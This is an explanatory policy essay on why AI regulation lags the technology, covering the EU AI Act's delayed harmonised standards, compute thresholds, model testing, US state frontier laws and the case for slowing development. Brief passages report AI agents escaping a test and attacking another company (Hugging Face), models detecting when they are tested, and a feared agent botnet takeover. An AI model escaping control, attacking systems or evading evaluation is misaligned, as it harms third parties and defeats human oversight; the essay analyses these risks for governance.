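| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | – |

Fable 5 scored about 37 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators settled the rules in 2023. That is more than twice the gain from GPT-4 to o1. Much of this progress makes little difference to a rule on hiring software, because the software can be biased whichever model it runs on. It matters more for the duties on model providers, because negotiators agreed them before anyone had seen AI agents break out of a test and attack another company.

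The slow procedure had one advantage. The bill was still open about a year after ChatGPT's release, so Parliament and the member states could add a chapter on general-purpose models. If they had finished the Act in 2022, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and start the procedure again.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them during the first year. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

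### The making of a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. A company may ignore it and prove another way that it complies with the law. If the company follows the standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

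Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, are writing the AI standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21. Experts from industry, universities and civil society can join it through their national bodies. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), can also send comments, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

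EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. It covers the procedures a company uses to design, document and monitor its AI systems. The table compares the dates for EN 18286 with the average times for 2024 in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*.

| Step | What happens | Average time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission prepares and adopts a request for standards | 1.7 years | Adopted May 2023 |
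| Drafting | JTC 21's experts write the text, and consultants for the Commission check it against the law | 3.1 years, including the enquiry and vote | From May 2023 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | 12 weeks | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the final text | Part of the 3.1 years | Closed 11 June 2026 |
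| Assessment and citation | The Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | 1.2 years | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that for EN 18286, this presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The standard leaves most of the technical requirements to other standards, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". For example, a company can follow EN 18286 closely without knowing how accurate its hiring software has to be.

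EN 18286 took three years and five months from request to citation, compared with an average of about 4.3 years. It was still late, because the Commission's request of May 2023 set a deadline of April 2025, which allowed only 23 months for drafting that usually takes more than three years. The Commission later extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

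### Where the standards stand

The request covers ten subjects. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, reached the public enquiry more than fifteen months behind schedule (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months behind (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

| Subject | Enquiry planned | Enquiry opened | State |
|---|---|---|---|
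| Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | – | May 2026 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Draft, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Draft, with publication forecast for May 2027 |
| Data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | – | – | In development |

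The forecasts date from June 2026. In October, the Parliament's researchers still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

JTC 21 has produced many other documents. By July 2026 it had published 18 and was working on 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. These may be useful, but they took experts' time and do not give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act.

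### Reasons for the delay

JTC 21 began this work before the law was final. The Commission requested the standards fourteen months before the EU published the Act, while Parliament and the member states were still changing the requirements.

The committee also wrote some standards from scratch. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), it declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and rights. For example, a bank could manage its own risks well and still treat loan applicants unfairly.

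Joint work might not have saved time anyway, since harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts took 4.4 years to draft on average, compared with 3.1 years for purely European ones.

Standards for AI are also harder to write than most product safety standards. Engineers can measure the force with which a lift door closes and agree on a limit. They can also measure how often hiring software rejects women compared with men, but which differences are unlawful is partly a legal judgement. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

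CEN and CENELEC attribute much of the delay in drafting harmonised standards to the extra procedures these require, including reviews by the Commission's consultants. Their figures support this better for standards based on international texts than for European ones. A European standard without these procedures takes 2.6 years to draft, only half a year less than a harmonised one. For standards based on international texts, the difference is 1.8 years.

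The two bodies also say they account for around half of the total time. By their figures, drafting and submitting a purely European standard takes them 3.4 of the six years, though that includes waiting for the consultants. They published these figures in response to a March 2026 parliamentary debate in which speakers put the average at eight years, so they had a reason to stress the Commission's share.

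### Shortcuts in the drafting

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took three measures to speed up the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they first stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries. In October they asked it to form a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry.

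CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The cybersecurity and logging standards are already forecast for later than that.

The law firm CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. Supporters replied that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. But if JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a trade union finds a serious gap, the standard may therefore be published before the gap is fixed, and companies may have to adapt to two versions in quick succession.

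Outsiders already found the drafting difficult to follow. In January 2025, an organisation preparing a report on the process questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. The organisation later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

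### The postponement

The EU changed the AI Act's deadlines much faster than it had written the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the member states on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was eight months after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

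The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, by sixteen months, to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date when their enforcement starts. It also banned AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

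The Commission had wanted the starting dates to depend on when it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The duties would have begun six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI in regulated products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these, but the standards may still not be ready. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard in May 2027, as forecast, and the Commission takes its 2026 average of 0.7 years to cite it, the presumption of conformity will begin in February 2028, two months after the duties start. If citation is as quick as for EN 18286, the presumption would begin around September 2027.

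Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes the old deadline as unrealistic for many businesses because the standards and the official guidance were unfinished. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but it did not release a draft until May. A company that had built its procedures before then might have had to redo them.

Small companies have more to lose when standards are missing, because they have fewer lawyers to work out another way to comply. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, from start-ups to larger firms such as Mistral, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Companies can comply without them, but at greater cost.

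Besides the missing standards, there were delays by member states in setting up the authorities and systems for assessing compliance, according to the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). Where the Act requires an outside check, even a company with perfect documentation could have had trouble finding an approved body to carry it out.

Critics say the postponement delayed protections that people had been promised. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider plans for digital law. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still use data-protection and discrimination law. But the employer will not yet have to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight, and the software's maker will not yet have to meet the Act's rules on data quality.

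The deferral can last longer than sixteen months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* notes that high-risk systems already in use before the new dates generally fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the software's design. The Act already had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus extended it to systems that companies put into use during the extra months.

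The case for delay is stronger for some duties than for others. A maker of medical software may need a standard to know what level of cybersecurity the authorities will accept. An employer can tell workers that it will use a high-risk system on them without waiting for a standard, but the Omnibus postponed that duty too. A narrower law could have kept the original date for such simple duties.

A postponement also weakens the pressure to finish the standards. Companies supply many of the experts who write them, and may have little reason to hurry if late standards delay their own obligations. The evidence does not show that anyone delayed deliberately, and the original schedule was unrealistic. But if the EU moves the dates again in 2027, companies that prepared early will have gained little by doing so.

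### The Code of Practice

The EU used a faster method for general-purpose models. The Act required the Commission's AI Office to arrange a code of practice on how model providers could meet their duties. Nearly a thousand participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts and took comments on each. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, nine months after the opening meeting and ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

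The chairs could work quickly because they decided what went into the text. Participants could object, but no national bodies had to approve the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, two of the concerns the 2026 incidents raised.

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Signatories can use it to show how they comply, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, as the Parliament's researchers point out. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that they meet them.

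Some of the Code's wording also needed explanation later. One commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* analysed how to interpret that commitment and offered a detailed checklist. A standards committee might have settled such details before publication, but model providers would have had no common guide while they waited.

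The Commission has since supported a second code, on marking AI-generated content. Independent experts wrote it with comments from hundreds of stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

### ISO and the American institute

ISO says that an international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, in December 2023, more than two and a half years before EN 18286 was ready. Companies can get certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but certification does not give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

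The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works faster because it can publish voluntary guidance in its own name. It asked for public input on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published the first version in January 2023. In October 2023 the president ordered it to write a companion guide for generative AI, which it finished in July 2024.

| Document | Period | Time | Legal effect |
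|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide for generative AI | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months | Voluntary guidance |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 to January 2023 | 18 months | Voluntary guidance |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal to publication | About 3 years | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
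| EN 18286 | May 2023 to October 2026 | 3 years 5 months | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The documents with less legal force took less time, partly because a mistake in them does less damage. Companies can ignore NIST's advice if it turns out to be wrong. But if a harmonised standard is too weak, companies that follow it can sell inadequate systems, and the authorities then have to prove that the systems break the law.

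In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the process for all harmonised standards, which it expects to cut the average time from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim versions of standards to support their claims of conformity, and allow other organisations to write standards when the need is urgent. Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

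As of that month, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it had started preparing a request then, the first standard would arrive in late 2032 at the average speed in 2024, or in late 2030 at the speed the Commission hopes to reach. By comparison, the leading model went from GPT-4 to Fable 5 in a little over three years.

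## How fixed rules age, and rules built to be updated

A rule starts to age while its authors are still writing it. If some measure of a technology doubles every D months and a rule takes R months to apply, the measure has by then grown by a factor of

2^(R/D).

The EU's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, it would have grown about 52-fold in those 40 months. If a new law took as long and the doubling time stayed at four months, the fast end of the United Nations panel's range, task length would grow about 1,000-fold.

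| Rule and time taken | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 9 months | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 18 months | 5.9-fold | 23-fold |
| EU AI Act, 40 months | 52-fold | 1,000-fold |

To keep the growth below fourfold, a rule has to apply within two doubling times, which means 14 months at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

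Regulators can't be sure of the doubling time, D, when they start. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every 8 months. By May 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months (Shah, 2026, *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Someone planning eighteen months ahead would have expected roughly fivefold growth on the first estimate and fourteenfold on the second.

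These factors measure how far the technology has moved since the rule's authors looked at it, not how dangerous it has become. Growth from one second to 52 seconds gives the same factor as growth from one hour to 52 hours, but only the second would worry a regulator much. The factor also depends on the scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 40 months at the recent rate adds about 47 points, and nobody can convert those points into a probability of harm. Danger may also rise suddenly. A small improvement that makes a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon matters more than all the growth before it.

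Parts of the same law can become outdated at very different speeds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a duty that makes as much sense for a model built in 2030 as for one built in 2025. The law also defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computation, which starts to become outdated as soon as it is set.

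### Compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26, so their laws cover fewer models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Better algorithms make such a threshold weaker. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches a tenth of its original level after

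t = log 10 / log g years.

With a threefold improvement each year, the estimate used in the earlier feedback calculation, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in 2.1 years. With a sixfold improvement each year, it does so in 1.3 years. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. A developer could match a model at that threshold with 10^24 FLOP by early 2026 at the threefold rate, or by the spring of 2025 at the sixfold rate.

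Smaller models may gain less from efficiency improvements. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the lower estimate for small training runs, a tenfold saving takes 5.7 years. The threshold may remain effective for longer than the simple calculation implies, because the models that fall below it are the smaller ones.

Companies keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold also covers more of them each year. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the frontier.

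Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the law is for. A legislature has to lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model able to help build a weapon, but raise it as training runs grow if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. SB 53 mainly takes the second approach, since it directs officials to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on the frontier. But according to its opening findings, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and this may need another law.

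Another objection is that training is only part of the computation. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains on complex problems when a model can use more computing power before it answers. In AISI's cyber tests, models were limited to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and thinks recent models would do better with more. A user could therefore make a model more capable without adding to its training total. SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, but not the computation used when it runs.

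Training compute still has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether the law will apply. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and how much computation people will use to run it is even harder to predict. A compute threshold works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

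### Tests and release dates

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 and finished training at least one unreleased model, according to dates in The Indian Express. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR published its findings and ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so an eleven-week assessment could not have fitted between the two Fable releases.

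METR was studying Anthropic's pace, so its finding doesn't become obsolete with the next model release, though it can still go out of date. Infobae reports that the documentation for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold. METR's central figure was higher because it included newer models.

Reviews of a company's own safety claims take time too. On 8 May, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. By then the report had been out for more than two months, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview.

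Even a completed test may describe an outdated version of a model. About a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version on two simulated networks. This version broke through the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this problem by stating the period it covers. It assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

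Testers can often find a flaw faster than they can establish that a model is safe. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office investigation in which staff posed as attackers. They obtained usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid from four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, in less than twelve hours in each case. If they had failed, twelve hours would have been far too short to show that nobody else could succeed. A short test before release can therefore stop some dangerous models, but it can't show that the rest are safe.

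A tester also needs access to models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before launching it for approved partners on 1 September 2026. Anthropic had reportedly given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time it had left AISI out, and it had not explained why. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get new models from either company. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

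AISI's difficulty here came from its reliance on companies agreeing to have their models tested, not from the speed of AI progress. Mondaq regards the Mythos 5.1 decision as showing the limits of that arrangement. In September a committee of the British Parliament called for AISI to be put on a statutory footing.

In the United States, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. These testers would need funding, and Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

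Companies could also save outside testers time by hosting them permanently. Testers spend much of an assessment learning how a company works and what its data mean, and a permanent team needs to do that only once. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish describes in ETV Bharat as a separate commitment from METR's assessment.

### Three state laws

American states have passed the most detailed laws on frontier models so far. California passed the first in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, finalized in March 2026, and Illinois with SB 315 that July. The laws are very similar apart from the audit provisions in Illinois's, according to DLA Piper (2026).

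| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Every year |
| How the details can change | State department recommends, legislature decides | New state office can make rules | State agency can issue guidance |

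Illinois legislators worked quickly once they decided to act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill lay idle for over a year from April 2025, then passed both chambers within 18 days of the first floor amendment. No House member voted against it. The audits start 19 months after that vote, and the drift formula gives 7-fold to 27-fold growth over that period.

### Powers to change a threshold

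Lawmakers can let officials change a number in a law without a new law being passed. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. These powers could cut the response time from years to months, but only if the Commission uses them.

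California considered a similar power twice. In 2024, an amended version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

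New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An executive order from the Trump administration went further by letting the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training computation makes a model a "frontier model". One person can change that definition quickly, but the testing scheme that uses it is voluntary.

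A new administration could use the same power to weaken a rule as easily as to update it. It could raise a threshold until hardly any model exceeded it, without needing a vote in the legislature. California's legislators kept control of the definitions, accepting that changes would be slower.

### Yearly reviews in California

SB 53 requires two annual reviews, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In one, large developers (those with revenue above $500 million) must review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". They must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

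California's Department of Technology conducts the other review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must assess whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology. It must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law applied, and whether outsiders could check this. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on them.

Suppose the first report recommends a new threshold and legislators pass it in 2027. Most Californian laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from January 2028, 27 months after SB 53 became law. If efficiency tripled each year, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen about twelvefold by then.

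Other duties in the law keep pace better because an event triggers them. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so more frequent releases lead to more frequent reports. Reporting is slower for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state a summary of their risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

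Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* praises these duties as a continuous feedback loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency is not enough. The objection is fair, because a developer can publish an honest account of weak safeguards and still comply with most of the law, so the loop improves safety only if someone acts on the reports.

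### Independent verifiers and audits

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, relies on private experts to keep the tests up to date. The state sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", and each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. A verifier could adopt a new test in days, without waiting for a change in the law.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and requires it to review them regularly. Verifiers don't have to report on their methods until at least a year after winning state approval. If the agency uses all its time, the first reports won't be due until 2029.

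The law doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier as a condition of developing or deploying a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to use a verifier is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

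A verifier may also take payment from the company it assesses. The fee can't depend on the result, but a strict verifier could still lose the next contract to a more lenient one. The state can suspend or remove verifiers that have conflicts of interest or don't follow appropriate standards, but how well this works depends largely on how closely it monitors them.

A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the public can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But SB 813 still allows developers to assess their own systems.

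Ten weeks after signing SB 813, and before it took effect, Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had also ordered his agencies to speed up their work on the two new laws.

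From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an outside compliance audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that releases a new model every ten weeks will release about five between audits. An audit of how the company makes decisions can remain useful for the whole year, unlike a test of a single model.

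A compliance audit also has a narrower purpose than a safety test. Developers write their own frameworks under the Illinois law, so an auditor may find that a company has fully complied with a weak one. The fines are small too, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is at most 0.6% of a covered company's revenue. New York's legislators removed compulsory audits from their bill before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

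### Incident reports

Accident reports can reach officials within days, much sooner than an annual review. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident after its discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar 24-hour rule for emergencies.

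SB 53 also allows its requirements to be updated in one way. If the federal government introduces reporting duties at least as strict as the state's, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with those instead.

The weak point is SB 53's definition of an incident, which covers four kinds of event. The first two are a death or injury caused by stolen model weights and one caused by a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so it would probably count only if it met the fourth definition. Newsom's recommendations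 would expand incident reporting.

Other developers may also have to wait to learn from individual reports, because the state keeps them out of public records and publishes an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027.

Liu separates the time authorities need to notice a problem from the time they need to respond, and counts only substantive responses, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review, not public statements. By that standard, incident reports shorten only the time needed to notice a problem. A state can learn of an escaped AI agent within 72 hours and still take years to change its rules for testing agents.

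### Duties triggered by capability

A law can attach duties to a level of capability, so that lawmakers don't have to guess when models will become dangerous. For instance, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the law could require its developer to secure it to a certain standard. Such a rule doesn't become outdated the way a compute threshold does, because it applies to any model that reaches that level, however much computation it took.

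SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. The law leaves the levels to the companies, so two developers can set different thresholds.

A framework from Senator Mark Kelly would move that decision to public bodies. According to Kornbluh, Kelly wants NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already work under similar biosafety levels. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards, which is ambitious because NIST took nine months to write even a voluntary guide for generative AI.

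This approach needs tests that officials can trust, but models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The rule would also have to specify the test conditions. A model that fails to break into a network when given 2.5 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, so a developer could keep its model below the legal threshold by choosing the smaller budget.

Some dangers will become clear only after a model is released. Newsom's plan would let California order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and would require companies to prepare a verified way to do it. That could reduce the response time to hours for a model on the company's own servers, but it would do little about copies already downloaded or stolen.

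### Expiry dates and default rules

Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, so that they must later decide whether to keep it. Congress attached expiry dates to 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, the power behind the collection of phone records, lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on an extension. An expiry date can therefore lead to near-automatic renewal, or to the loss of a rule that most legislators wanted to keep in some form.

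An expiry date on an AI law would also reward delay, because a company that disliked the law would only have to keep legislators from agreeing to renew it before it expired. SB 813 has no expiry date.

Kornbluh proposes firm deadlines for regulators, with default rules that take effect if they miss one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the disposal of certain wastes on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. If the default is strict, companies want the regulator to finish its work. When the technical standards for the AI Act were late, the EU instead postponed the duties.

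A strict default can do damage if the regulator is late for good reasons. A ban on every untested model, for example, would also block harmless ones while testers worked through the queue. The default would need to be one that society could tolerate for a year or two.

### The case for waiting

All these remedies assume that a quick response is worthwhile. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that the best answer to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. He takes the idea from finance, where a "real option" gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company facing an uncertain market may do better to hold the option until it knows more. A regulator that acts early may likewise be stuck with a bad rule when waiting could have let it write a better one.

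A simple calculation shows when this works. Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, C the cost of a rule that would prevent the harm, and L the harm that happens while the regulator waits for evidence. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs p(C + L), because the regulator pays for the rule only if the technology turns out to be harmful, but also suffers the harm in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper if

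pL < (1 − p)C.

Suppose the probability of harm is 10% and the rule costs $10 billion. Waiting is then better if the harm in the meantime would be less than $90 billion, as it clearly would be for many risks, such as an annoying chatbot or a product that misleads a few customers.

The calculation assumes that the rule will cost the same if it is adopted later, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that it will often cost more. If the delay made the rule five times as expensive, the limit in the example would fall from $90 billion to $50 billion.

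Rinehart also thinks that critics overlook the tools governments already have. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, agree with him that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Compute thresholds are a good example of this risk, since a legislature can write a precise number into law and then leave it there for years, even as it becomes outdated.

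Rinehart's argument is weakest where the harm is permanent. A government can't recall a spreading pathogen or every copy of a stolen model the way it can recall a faulty car. L may then be so large that even a small probability outweighs the cost of the rule. Rinehart answers that rushed state laws are a poor way to deal with speculative risks, which belong at the federal level. He adds that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But detection helps only if there is still time to act. Congress also seems unlikely to pass a general AI law soon, so the choice may be between state rules and none.

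Waiting to regulate is useful only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. This supports early rules on incident reporting and access for testers, which impose a relatively small burden and produce the evidence needed for later decisions. The case for writing detailed technical requirements now is weaker, unless someone has the power to change them. Safeguards against irreversible harms have to be in place before the evidence is complete, and the remaining way to gain time is to slow the technology.

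## Slowing the development cycle

When a technology changes faster than regulators can respond, a government can speed up the response or slow down the changes. It could require AI companies to delay a training run, wait before using a new model in their own research, or pause development until they have better safeguards. Each of these measures would leave more time between consequential changes, so institutions could deal with each one without having to work faster.

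### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it is helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

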